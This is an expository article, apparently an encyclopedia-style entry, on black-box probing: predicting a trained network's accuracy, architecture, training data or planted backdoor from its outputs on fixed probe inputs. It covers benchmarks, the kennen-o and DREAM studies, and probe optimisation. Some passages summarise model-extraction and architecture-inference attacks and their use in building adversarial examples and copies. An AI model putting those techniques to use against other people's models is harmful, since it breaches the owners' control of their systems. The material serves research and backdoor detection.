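# Black-box probing: classifying neural networks by their outputs on fixed inputs

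## Predicting the properties of a trained network

Black-box probing predicts a property of a trained neural network from its behaviour alone, such as its accuracy, its training data, its architecture, or the presence of a backdoor. An investigator feeds the network a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and passes the recorded outputs to a classifier. The classifier was trained on the same kind of record from many other networks with known properties. A backdoor, or Trojan, is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a sign-reading network with a backdoor might pass every ordinary test but still read any sign with a small yellow sticker on it as a speed limit.

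The method belongs to weight-space learning, a field that treats trained networks as data. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, define the problem as using networks $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to build a classifier $C$ that predicts the label $y$ of a new network $f$. The label can be a category, such as the dataset the network was trained on, or a number, such as its accuracy. The labelled networks are called the model population (also "model zoo", or "shadow models" in security papers). Each example is a whole trained network, which is one reason most networks in this literature are tiny.

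The usual motive for predicting a network's properties is that public hubs such as Hugging Face hold more than a million models, many without information about their training. Users can test a model on labelled examples, but Kahana and colleagues point out that the right data may be unavailable or unknown. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that held-out test data would probably give "a very strong baseline" for predicting accuracy, and say that they study weights mainly to learn how training works. So there is little need for these prediction methods when labelled data is available and accuracy is the only question. The case for them is stronger for properties that no ordinary test set measures, such as the origin of the training data or a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

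The other motive for probing is to study models that run on their owners' servers. Customers send these models inputs through an interface and get outputs back, which is all the access probing needs. Kahana and colleagues call this a side benefit, and their experiments use small research networks, not commercial interfaces.

### What an investigator can see of a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. The simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes its input $x_0$ through a series of layers,

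$$x_{m+1}=\sigma(W_{m+1}x_m+b_{m+1}),$$

where the matrix $W$ holds the weights, the vector $b$ holds the biases, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once the architecture is settled, the weights and biases ("the weights", for short) determine the output for every possible input.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A program calculates how a measure of error would change with each weight, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The same procedure can adjust an input while the weights stay fixed, and probing methods use this to improve their probes. A network that sorts images into classes produces one raw score per class, called a logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

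An investigator with query access can submit inputs to a network and read its outputs. One with weight access can also compute gradients through the network and record the activations of its hidden layers. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish probing that keeps only the outputs from probing that also keeps the hidden activations. Interfaces to commercial models do not normally expose hidden activations, so they allow only the first kind of probing.

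The target network is treated as a black box, but the networks used to prepare the probes may not be. Optimising probes by gradient descent requires gradients through the networks in the model population. The investigator usually has the weights of these networks, having trained or downloaded them.

### Neuron permutation

With weight access, the natural first idea is to write all the weights out as one long list and train a standard classifier on such lists. The trouble with it shows up in a network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons:

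$$h_1=\sigma(2x+1),\qquad h_2=\sigma(-x+4),\qquad f(x)=3h_1+5h_2.$$

Listing the input weights, then the biases, then the output weights gives $(2,-1,\;1,4,\;3,5)$. Swapping the two neurons, so that the old $h_2$ comes first, changes the list to $(-1,2,\;4,1,\;5,3)$. Every position differs, but the network still computes the same function. For $x=2$ and ReLU, the hidden values change from $(5,2)$ to $(2,5)$, and the output is 25 both times.

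*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule using a permutation matrix $P$. Replacing $W_1$ with $P^{T}W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P$, and reordering the biases to match, does not change the function. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, and the counts for separate hidden layers multiply. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, a size that recurs in the benchmarks below, therefore has $(32!)^2$ orderings, or about $7\times10^{70}$.

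A standard classifier treats each position in its input as a feature with a stable meaning, like the top-left pixel of a photograph. Positions in a list of weights have no such meaning, because nothing makes two training runs from different random starts put their neurons in the same order. Navon and colleagues tested classifiers on networks that each store a picture of a handwritten digit. An MLP that read the flat weights identified the digit 17.55% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Adding copies with randomly reordered neurons to its training data raised its accuracy to only 29.26%, while an architecture designed to ignore neuron order reached 85.71%.

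The damage depends on the property being predicted, though. Unterthiner and colleagues used boosted decision trees to predict the test accuracy of small image classifiers from their flat weights, and explained 97% of the variance. Accuracy is presumably related to coarse features of the weights, such as their overall size, that reordering doesn't change. Consistent with this, predictions from 56 summary statistics of each network's weights did slightly better, at 98.4%.

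### Reading the weights or running the network

Parameter-based methods predict a property from the weights without running the network. In an early example, *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image classifiers under random settings, then trained further classifiers to recover those settings, including the dataset and the optimiser, from the raw weights. Much of the later work addresses permutation, since reordering a layer's hidden neurons rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Some methods reduce each layer to statistics that do not depend on order. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) describes sorting each network's hidden neurons by a fixed key before passing them to a plain MLP. In *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024) turn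 the network into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, so that reordering the neurons produces the same graph.

Probing methods run each network on the probes and concatenate its outputs into a response vector. Permuting the hidden neurons doesn't change this vector because it contains only outputs, and the input pixels and class scores are in the same order for every network in the population. However, according to *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (2026), this approach leaves useful structure in the weights unused.

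Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, call the two families mechanistic and functionalist, while *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls them "model-based" and "model-free". A method can also combine the two. Kofinas and colleagues, for example, can attach each neuron's activations on a set of learned inputs to its node in their graph.

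Kahana and colleagues compare reading a network's weights to static analysis in software security, where an analyst inspects a program's binary code without executing it. They compare probing to dynamic analysis, where the analyst runs the program on chosen inputs and watches what it does. Dynamic methods often do better on programs, which they took as a reason to expect more from probing, though this still has to be tested by experiment. Probing also shares a known weakness of dynamic analysis, which exercises only the parts of a program that the chosen inputs reach. Ordinary inputs do not trigger a backdoor, for example, so probing with them can miss it.

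### Methods that resemble black-box probing

In research on what networks represent internally, the word "probe" has an older meaning. It refers to a small classifier, usually linear, that reads one network's hidden activations and predicts something about the current input, such as whether a word is a noun. Black-box probing instead keeps the inputs fixed and predicts a property of the network. Weight-space papers use the word in a third sense. In Heo, Seo and Yoo's *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), probes are vectors passed through a single weight matrix, which requires access to the weights.

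Benchmark testing also runs many models on fixed inputs, but it scores each model by the share of its answers that are correct. A probe doesn't need a correct answer, so it can be an image that no label fits, as long as networks with different properties respond to it differently.

Model extraction uses queries to copy a network, either by recovering its weights or by building a second network that behaves like it. Kahana and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others recovered the exact weights of one layer of a black-box model. Property prediction recovers much less information, often a single label, but it needs a labelled population of comparable networks, which extraction in principle does not.

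Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in a network's training data. Reza Shokri and others, whose work Eilertsen and colleagues review, did this by training an attack model on a network's outputs, a method close to black-box probing. However, membership inference concerns one record and one network, and the natural query is the record itself. Work by Giuseppe Ateniese and others, covered in the same review, is closer to black-box probing. They trained many models on data with different statistics, then trained a meta-classifier to infer properties of a target model's undisclosed training data. Their targets were hidden Markov models and support vector machines, two older kinds of learned model.

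### The standard benchmarks

Four test tasks recur in the literature. Two use implicit neural representations (INRs). An INR is a small network that stores one image by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its brightness. The other two use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images by sliding small filters across them.

| Benchmark | Networks | One probe | Property to predict | Score |
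|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INR | One per image, two hidden layers of 32 neurons; 55,000 for training, 5,000 for validation, 10,000 for testing | A pair of coordinates | Which digit the image shows | Accuracy |
| Fashion-MNIST INR | As above | A pair of coordinates | Which type of clothing the image shows | Accuracy |
| CIFAR10-GS | 29,999 CNNs of one architecture, 4,970 weights each | A greyscale image | Test accuracy | Kendall's tau |
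| CIFAR10 Wild Park | 117,241 snapshots of 2,800 CNNs of varied architecture | An image | Test accuracy | Kendall's tau |

Navon and colleagues built the INR sets. The task of classifying them is artificial, since anyone with query access could request all 784 pixels, draw the image and look at it. It is useful for testing whether a method can detect what a network contains. It also favours probing, because each probe returns the value at one point of the image that determines the label. Scores are comparable only between studies that train on the same number of INRs per image. On Fashion-MNIST, training on ten INRs per image instead of one raised the accuracy of Navon and colleagues' method from 67% to 75%.

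Unterthiner and colleagues created CIFAR10-GS by training one small CNN under each of 30,000 random settings on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best network classified 56% of its test images correctly, and the most common result was about 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. They used a single random seed per setting because having near-identical networks in both the predictor's training and test data would make prediction look easier than it is.

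Kofinas and colleagues made Wild Park harder by varying the number of layers, filter sizes, activation functions and skip connections. Many parameter-based methods accept only one architecture, so they cannot run on Wild Park. Here too, all snapshots from one training run stay on the same side of the split.

### Kendall's tau and AUC

Kendall's tau measures how well a predictor ranks networks by accuracy. Take every pair of networks, count the pairs that the predictor puts in the right order ($A$) and in the wrong order ($B$), and, if there are no ties, compute

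$$\tau=\frac{A-B}{A+B}.$$

Suppose three networks have true accuracies of 30%, 40% and 50%, and the predictions are 35%, 33% and 60%. The predictor orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so $\tau=1/3$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random guessing about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order. Because $\tau$ depends only on the order, not on the size of the errors, a predictor that puts every network 20 points too high still scores 1.

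For yes-or-no properties such as the presence of a backdoor, the usual score is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If one network in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean networks will raise about fifty false alarms for every backdoored network.

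## Representing a network by its outputs and classifying them

### The response vector

The response vector of a network $f$ joins its outputs on $k$ fixed probes $p_1,\dots,p_k$ end to end:

$$r(f)=\big(f(p_1),\,f(p_2),\,\dots,\,f(p_k)\big).$$

With $k$ probes and $m$ numbers per output, the response vector $r(f)$ has $km$ entries. A digit classifier that returns ten class probabilities gives 1,000 numbers on 100 probe images. An INR returns one brightness value per pair of coordinates, so 128 probes give 128 numbers. Sarangi and colleagues arrange the same numbers in an $m \times k$ matrix with one column per probe.

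The property classifier $C$ takes the response vector and returns a prediction, $\hat y=C(f(p_1),\dots,f(p_k))$. It gets no other information about the network.

The probes and classes must be in the same order for every network because $C$ has separate weights for each position in the vector. If position 37 holds the score for "seven" on the fourth probe for one network, it must hold that score for all networks in the population. The order of the probes can be chosen arbitrarily, but matching the classes requires the networks' outputs to have a shared meaning, which isn't the case in many real collections of models.

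The response vector depends on the weights only through the function they compute, so permuting neurons or making any other change that preserves this function does not affect it. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights does not change the output. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, allow a larger family of such changes. Sarangi and colleagues point out that parameter-based methods have to deal with these changes, while probing avoids them.

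Networks with different architectures can share one classifier because the length of $r(f)$ depends on the number of probes and outputs, not on the number of layers or neurons. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) lists the lack of a common representation as one of the main obstacles to classifying networks, since two networks may differ in depth, width and activation function. Outputs on a shared set of inputs provide that representation. The targets need not be neural networks, and *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) studies similar vectors built from generative models' responses to queries.

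### Two functions and three probes

Take two small networks with the same pair of hidden ReLU neurons, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, but different output weights:

$$f(x)=h_1+h_2=|x|,\qquad g(x)=h_1+0\cdot h_2=\max(0,x).$$

Probe both at $-1$, $0$ and $2$. At $-1$ the hidden values are $(0,1)$, so $f$ returns 1 and $g$ returns 0. At $0$ both return 0. At $2$ the hidden values are $(2,0)$, and both return 2. The response vectors are therefore

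$$r(f)=(1,0,2),\qquad r(g)=(0,0,2).$$

Swapping the hidden neurons of $g$ changes its list of input and output weights from $(1,-1,\;1,0)$ to $(-1,1,\;0,1)$, so every entry is different. At the probe $-1$ the hidden values are now $(1,0)$, and the output is still $0\cdot1+1\cdot0=0$. The other two outputs don't change either, so $r(g)$ is still $(0,0,2)$. Swapping the hidden neurons of $f$ also leaves its outputs unchanged. Building $g$ from a single hidden neuron would give the same vector too.

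A linear classifier on the first coordinate separates the two functions. It computes the score $r_1-\tfrac12$ and labels the network "absolute value" if the score is positive, so $f$ scores $+\tfrac12$ and $g$ scores $-\tfrac12$. The functions agree wherever $x\ge0$, so the other two probes don't help separate them, and adding more probes there wouldn't either. A good probe can also provide more than a binary label. Networks that compute $\max(0,x)+a\max(0,-x)$ all give $(a,0,2)$, so the output at $-1$ is the value of $a$.

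### Training the property classifier

The investigator chooses the adjustable numbers in $C$ to minimise the average error over the model population,

$$\min_C\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(C(r(f_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

The loss $L$ is typically cross-entropy when the property is a category and squared error when it is a number (Kahana et al.). Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that $C$ gives to the true label. Suppose a classifier in the example above turns the score into a probability of "absolute value" equal to $1/(1+e^{-10(r_1-1/2)})$. For $f$, this probability is 0.993, so the loss is 0.007. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693.

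If the probes are fixed in advance, the investigator runs each network on them only once. Training the classifier is then ordinary supervised learning on a table with one row per network. Most of the computation goes into producing the networks.

The classifier is usually a small MLP. Kahana and colleagues used six layers with a hidden width of 256. Kolouri and colleagues, who were detecting backdoors, used a simple softmax classifier on the concatenated logits.

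Kolouri and colleagues also tried pooling the outputs instead of concatenating them, by taking either the maximum or the average of each class score over all the probes. This shortens the vector from $km$ numbers to $m$, but the results were the same or worse, probably because pooling loses the information about which probe produced which output. In the toy example, the maximum over the three probes is 2 for both functions, so max-pooling can't distinguish them. Their averages differ (1 and 2/3), but $1.5\max(0,x)$ responds with $(0,0,3)$, which also averages 1. A shorter vector does give the classifier fewer weights to fit, which could help when the population is small.

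### Twelve properties of digit classifiers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) is an early systematic study of how much a response vector reveals about a network. The researchers chose classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits because each takes only about five minutes to train. All the networks share a template of a few convolutional layers, followed by a few fully connected layers and then ten digit scores. The researchers varied the architecture within this template, as well as the training procedure and the training data. This gave 18,144 possible combinations of settings, each with 1,000 possible random seeds. They sampled and trained 10,000 of these networks in 40 GPU-days.

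They then discarded every network with a validation accuracy below 98%, which left 8,582. They also combined networks that differed only in their random seed into ensembles, which brought the total to 11,282. In the standard experiment, they trained the property classifier on 5,000 of these and tested it on another 1,000, assigned at random.

The basic method, kennen-o, probes every network with the same random set of ordinary digit images from the validation set. The property classifier is an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and twelve output layers, one for each property. It did better than linear classifiers in preliminary tests. Its loss is the sum of the twelve cross-entropies. Two variants, kennen-i and kennen-io, also optimise the images.

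Oh and colleagues repeated the test with four output formats: the full probabilities, the ranking of the ten digits, the least likely digit alone, and the most likely digit alone. The table gives the results for 100 probes. Each percentage is the accuracy averaged over the possible values of a property, so a classifier gains nothing by always guessing the most common value.

| Property | Possible values | Chance | Probabilities | Ranking | Least likely digit | Most likely digit |
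|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 4 types | 25.0 | 80.6 | 63.7 | 48.6 | 31.2 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off neurons in training) | Yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 80.0 | 56.9 |
| Max-pooling layers | Yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 73.6 | 58.8 |
| Filter size | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 63.0 | 48.9 | 38.9 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 63.1 | 33.7 |
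| Number of weights | 8 size bands | 12.5 | 41.7 | 44.1 | 28.7 | 19.6 |
| Ensemble | Yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 62.4 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Optimiser | 3 types | 33.3 | 71.8 | 65.3 | 53.6 | 36.1 |
| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 35.3 |
| Amount of training data | All, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 66.2 | 45.9 | 33.3 |
| Portion of training data | 7 options | 14.3 | 90.0 | 86.6 | 51.4 | 30.7 |
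| **Average** | | **34.9** | **73.4** | **69.7** | **54.4** | **39.5** |

With full probabilities, the classifier's average accuracy is more than twice chance. Its results for the training procedure are more surprising than those for max-pooling or dropout, because the optimiser is not part of the finished model and can affect the network's outputs only through the weights. In 90% of cases, the classifier also identified which portion of MNIST a network had trained on, choosing among the whole set, two halves and four quarters. The probes came from the validation set, so no network had trained on any of them.

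The random split may make these numbers slightly too optimistic. It assigns networks one at a time, so an ensemble could be in the test set while its members, or networks that differ from them only in the seed, are in the training set.

### What access to scores is worth

Replacing the probabilities with a ranking lowers the score by only 3.7 points on average, and the ranking does better for the number of weights and for ensembles. Since the ranking can be computed from the probabilities, the probabilities contain at least as much information. The ranking's advantage in those two cases must therefore come from how well the MLP learned from 5,000 examples. The figures in the table show how much this classifier extracted from the outputs, which may be less than the outputs reveal.

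Keeping only the most likely digit from each output removes nearly all of the signal, leaving average accuracy only 4.6 points above chance. Every network in the population is at least 98% accurate on the validation images, so a typical network gives the correct digit for about 98 or more out of 100 of them, and the response vectors are almost identical across the population.

The least likely digit is much more informative, at 54.4%. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference to the uniformity of the top predictions. This is consistent with standard cross-entropy training, which rewards the probability given to the correct digit and does not depend on how the rest is divided among the other nine. Networks can therefore differ in how they divide it, and their architecture and training history can affect the result. When Oh and colleagues revealed the ranking one place at a time, the second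 most likely digit added far more than the first had, and the gains shrank from the third place on.

Someone who runs a model as a service and wants to hide how it was built therefore gains very little protection by withholding the scores but publishing the ranking of labels. Returning a single label protects a good deal, but only against an investigator who sends a hundred ordinary images. An investigator can learn more from single labels by using optimised images, or by sending a long sequence of queries and choosing each one based on the earlier answers.

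Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, take the second route. Their attack searches for inputs at which a ReLU neuron is about to switch on or off. A ReLU network is linear around any other input $x$, so $f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)$ is zero for a small step $\delta$. It is nonzero at a switching point, and the attacker can use several such measurements to solve for the neuron's weights up to a scale factor. The pattern of zeros among those weights gives the filter size, and its shift from neuron to neuron gives the spacing of the filters. When the network returns only labels, the attacker looks for switching points that also lie on the boundary between two classes.

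Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels alone, without using a population of models. For one small CNN with two convolutional layers, their method needed about 215,000 queries to find the architecture from raw outputs and about 1.5 million to recover all the weights. Kennen-o uses 100 queries and predicts the architecture imperfectly, but it also predicts training details such as the optimiser and batch size.

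### More probes, more networks, larger networks

Oh and colleagues found that average accuracy stopped improving at around 500 probes, with much of the gain already present at 100. Accuracy varied little with the choice of images. Its standard deviation over 100 random probe sets was about 1.2 percentage points, even with few probes. Searching among random digit images for a better set therefore seems to offer little benefit, and Oh and colleagues optimised the pixels instead.

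The number of networks was more of a constraint. They trained the property classifier on between 100 and 5,000 networks, and accuracy was still rising at 5,000, although each addition helped less than the one before.

Larger networks are too expensive to train by the thousand for this purpose. So for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Oh and colleagues used 19 existing classifiers from five architecture families. In each trial they held out one network per family, trained on the other 14, and predicted the families of the held-out five. Accuracy was 90.4% with 100 probes and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

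These scores are high for a classifier trained on 14 examples, but part of the task is easy. Both SqueezeNet networks misclassify about 42% of ImageNet images, while no other network in the set misclassifies more than 31%, so a rough measure of accuracy could identify them. The other four families overlap more in accuracy.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether knowing the target network's family helps an attacker make imperceptible changes to images that cause the target to misclassify them. Changes designed against networks from several families succeeded 82.2% of the time. Designing them against the predicted family raised this to 85.7%, and designing them against the true family raised it to 86.2%.

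### Targets unlike the population

In the random split, the test networks come from the same distribution as the networks used to train the classifier. An investigator can't assume this about an unknown model, so Oh and colleagues also made harder splits, in which every test network has some setting that no training network has. In one of them, the classifier trains on networks with two or three convolutional layers and is tested on networks with four.

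The classifier cannot be expected to name a value that it has never come across, so they scored it only on the remaining properties. They reported how much of the original advantage over chance survived:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy on the hard split}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on the random split}-\text{chance}}\times100\%.$$

| Training networks | Test networks | Normalised accuracy of kennen-o |
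|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 | 87.5% |
| 2 or 3 layers of each kind | 4 of each kind | 77.1% |
| SGD or Adam optimiser | RMSprop | 83.0% |
| SGD or Adam, batch size 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batch size 256 | 64.2% |
| Trained on the first or second quarter of the data | Third or fourth quarter | 83.5% |
| Trained on a quarter of the data | Half or all of it | 81.7% |

The worst case is when both the optimiser and the batch size are new. Combining its 64.2% with the figures in the earlier table gives an accuracy of roughly 61% on the other ten properties, down from 76% on the random split. Oh and colleagues conclude that missing a few settings is "not too damaging", but advise investigators to cover every setting they expect to meet. That seems fair for gaps of this size. However, all of these networks were small MNIST classifiers built on one template, and even the split by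 training data only exchanged some digits for others from the same collection.

### Targets trained on different data

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *DREAM*, tested a larger gap using three sets of pictures that showed the same seven classes of object as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained a kennen classifier on networks trained on the cartoons, then applied it to three target networks with the same architecture, one trained on each set. Its accuracy was about 80% on the cartoon network and about 40% on the other two, which is no better than guessing. With only three targets the figures are rough, but a drop this large is hard to explain as noise.

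In a later version of the study, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) used 5,000 training networks and 1,000 test networks for each set of pictures. They did the same for four collections of handwritten digits: MNIST, EMNIST, DIDA and USPS. In each test, they trained the property classifier on networks from all but one collection, then applied it to networks trained on the remaining one. They tested nine properties, using as probes 100 images drawn equally from the collections used for training.

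DREAM is designed to remove the traces of the training data from the response vector. It assumes that the investigator knows which classes the target can output and can collect several differently styled datasets that cover them. An encoder network compresses each response vector into 128 features. For each training collection, a discriminator network is trained to distinguish that collection's features from the rest. The encoder is trained to make the discriminators fail, while the property classifiers are trained to predict the nine properties from the same features. If this works, the features no longer reveal which collection a network was trained on, but they still reveal properties such as its activation function.

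| Collection left out | Chance | Plain property classifier | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.8% | 47.5% | 52.4% |
| Cartoons | 39.8% | 45.9% | 48.7% |
| Sketches | 39.8% | 43.3% | 51.5% |
| MNIST | 39.8% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| EMNIST | 39.8% | 50.1% | 56.9% |
| DIDA | 39.8% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| USPS | 39.8% | 44.2% | 48.0% |

DREAM beats the plain classifier every time, by 3 to 8 points, but its accuracy is still only 8 to 17 points above chance, well below the 80% that the plain method reached when the training data matched. These figures are averages, and accuracy varies widely between properties. On EMNIST, DREAM correctly identified whether a network used batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network, 91% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the same networks, it identified the number of convolutional layers 44% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

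Two more experiments suggest that the training data is the main problem. In one, Li and colleagues ensured that no test network had exactly the same combination of settings as any training network. With photographs left out, DREAM's accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%. In the other, they varied the number of training networks between 1,000 and 5,000 and saw no steady improvement. Oh and colleagues did see one, but their targets came from the same distribution as the training networks. Li and colleagues suspect that a larger population also brings more noise. A simpler possibility is that more networks of familiar kinds add little information about an unfamiliar one.

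Even a weak prediction of a network's architecture can help an attacker copy it. Li and colleagues used queries to train copies of an MNIST classifier with 86.4% accuracy. The copies reached 45.9% with a randomly chosen architecture, 62.8% with the architecture inferred by DREAM, and 68.5% with the true architecture.

### Learning an accident of the population

A property classifier reduces its loss by using whatever distinguishes the labelled networks, which may not be the property itself. Suppose that in the earlier example every absolute-value network in the population comes from someone who scales outputs up by 10%. The response vectors are then $(1.1,0,2.2)$ for these networks and $(0,0,2)$ for the others. The rule "third coordinate above 2.1" labels the whole population correctly, but it mislabels a new network that computes plain $|x|$, whose response vector is $(1,0,2)$.

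Image classifiers have the same weakness, which researchers call reliance on a spurious correlation. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that uses water in the background to recognise waterbirds and fails on land birds photographed over water. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learns the tissue stains of certain hospitals instead of the tumours, because most of the tumour images come from those hospitals.

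A classifier of networks can easily learn a property that is only correlated with the intended one. The 19 ImageNet classifiers all came from one software library, and members of the same family may have shared a training recipe. If so, a classifier trained on them could recognise the recipe rather than the architecture, and no test on those 19 networks could distinguish the two. That would require a network from one family trained with another family's recipe.

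Oh and colleagues were better protected against confounding in their MNIST experiments because they sampled combinations of settings at random, so networks with dropout, for example, were no more likely than others to have large filters. They also checked that accuracy did not reveal a network's settings. Mean validation accuracy was 98.6% or 98.7% for nearly every value of every architectural and training setting, although networks trained on all the data averaged 98.9% and those trained on a quarter of it averaged 98.5%.

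They found that the classifier confused networks of two and three layers, or three and four, more often than networks of two and four, and took this as a sign that it had learned something about depth rather than an artefact. The evidence is suggestive at best. If deeper networks in the population tended to be more confident, for instance, a classifier that measured only confidence would produce the same pattern of errors.

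The failure on photographs and sketches may have a different cause. Dropout could affect a network's outputs differently depending on whether the network was trained on cartoons or photographs. The classifier would then have learned a real sign of dropout, but one that holds only for cartoon networks. Training data strongly influences response vectors, since Oh and colleagues could tell apart networks trained on different quarters of MNIST. In either case, a random split will not reveal the problem, because the test networks share the peculiarities of the networks used to train the classifier. Detecting it requires holding out networks that differ in the suspected respect, as both studies did.

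Kahana and colleagues noticed that the more accurate networks in CIFAR10 Wild Park gave sharper predictions on the probes, with most of the probability on a few classes. To test whether their classifier relied on this sharpness, they reduced each output to its entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, which is low when the prediction is sharp. A classifier given only these entropies ranked the networks by accuracy with a Kendall's tau of 0.877, compared with about 0.93 for their classifier on full response vectors.

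So confidence alone accounts for much of the success at predicting accuracy, and confident networks in this population tend to be accurate. But multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every prediction more confident without changing the top class. The network's accuracy stays the same, but a classifier that relies on entropy would probably rate it too highly.

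## Optimising the probe inputs by gradient descent

### The joint objective

Oh and colleagues gained little from choosing different digit images as probes, but much more from changing the pixels. Gradient descent can make these changes because the property classifier's loss depends on the probes as well as on the classifier's own parameters $\theta$. The investigator minimises the loss over both together:

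$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_k,\;\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(C_\theta(f_i(p_1),\dots,f_i(p_k)),\,y_i\big).$$

In a directly optimised probe, every pixel is an adjustable number, much like a weight. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Policy Evaluation Networks* that for linear networks, learning the probes is the same as learning the first layer of a classifier that reads the network's weights directly. If $f(x)=w\cdot x$, its response vector is $(w\cdot p_1,\dots,w\cdot p_k)$. A classifier that takes $w$ as input computes the same $k$ numbers if its first layer has $k$ neurons with weights $p_1,\dots,p_k$. The equivalence breaks down for networks with hidden layers, where reordering the neurons changes the input to a classifier that reads the weights but leaves the probe responses unchanged.

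Optimising the probes risks overfitting because it can add many parameters. A hundred probes the size of MNIST images have 78,400 pixels in total, and Oh and colleagues had 5,000 networks to fit them on.

### One training step

The probes start as random noise or ordinary inputs. Each step uses a small batch of networks from the population (Kahana and colleagues used 32) and goes as follows:

1. Run every network in the batch on all $k$ probes, and join each network's outputs into a response vector.
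2. Pass each response vector to the classifier and compute the loss against the network's known label.
3. Work backwards from the loss through the classifier, to find how the loss would change with each output, and then through each network, to find how it would change with each pixel.
4. Average these gradients over the batch, and move the pixels and $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

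The weights of the networks stay frozen throughout. For network $i$ and probe $j$, the third step applies the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial p_j}=J_i(p_j)^{T}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f_i(p_j)},$$

where $J_i(p_j)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs at $p_j$. For an MNIST classifier this matrix has 10 rows and 784 columns.

Computing $J_i$ requires the weights of network $i$, so the investigator needs full access to the population. The target plays no part in the optimisation, so query access to it is enough. Kolouri and colleagues optimise their probes by backpropagation, so their statement that the method needs only the input-output relationship of the networks is true only of testing a network.

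An investigator without the population's weights could in principle estimate the gradients by changing one pixel at a time and querying again. Each gradient for one MNIST image takes 785 queries per network. The population must also consist of differentiable models, whereas fixed probes work with any model whose outputs can be written as numbers.

Optimisation also takes a lot of computation. The probes change at every step, so the investigator has to run the networks again each time and backpropagate through them. Kahana and colleagues say this takes resources comparable to those needed to train such a network, which they see as an obstacle for large ones. Oh and colleagues left optimised probes out of their ImageNet experiments for the same reason.

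### Moving one probe

The earlier functions, $f(x)=|x|$ and $g(x)=\max(0,x)$, show what the gradient does. With a single probe at $p=-0.1$, $f$ returns 0.1 and $g$ returns 0. Suppose the classifier computes the score $s=10r-0.5$ from the output $r$ and assigns "absolute value" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. This probability is 0.62 for $f$ and 0.38 for $g$, so the loss is 0.47 for each.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the true label (1 for $f$, 0 for $g$). Multiplying by the classifier's weight of 10 and by the slope of the function gives the gradient for the probe:

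$$f:\;(0.62-1)\times10\times(-1)=3.8,\qquad g:\;0.38\times10\times0=0.$$

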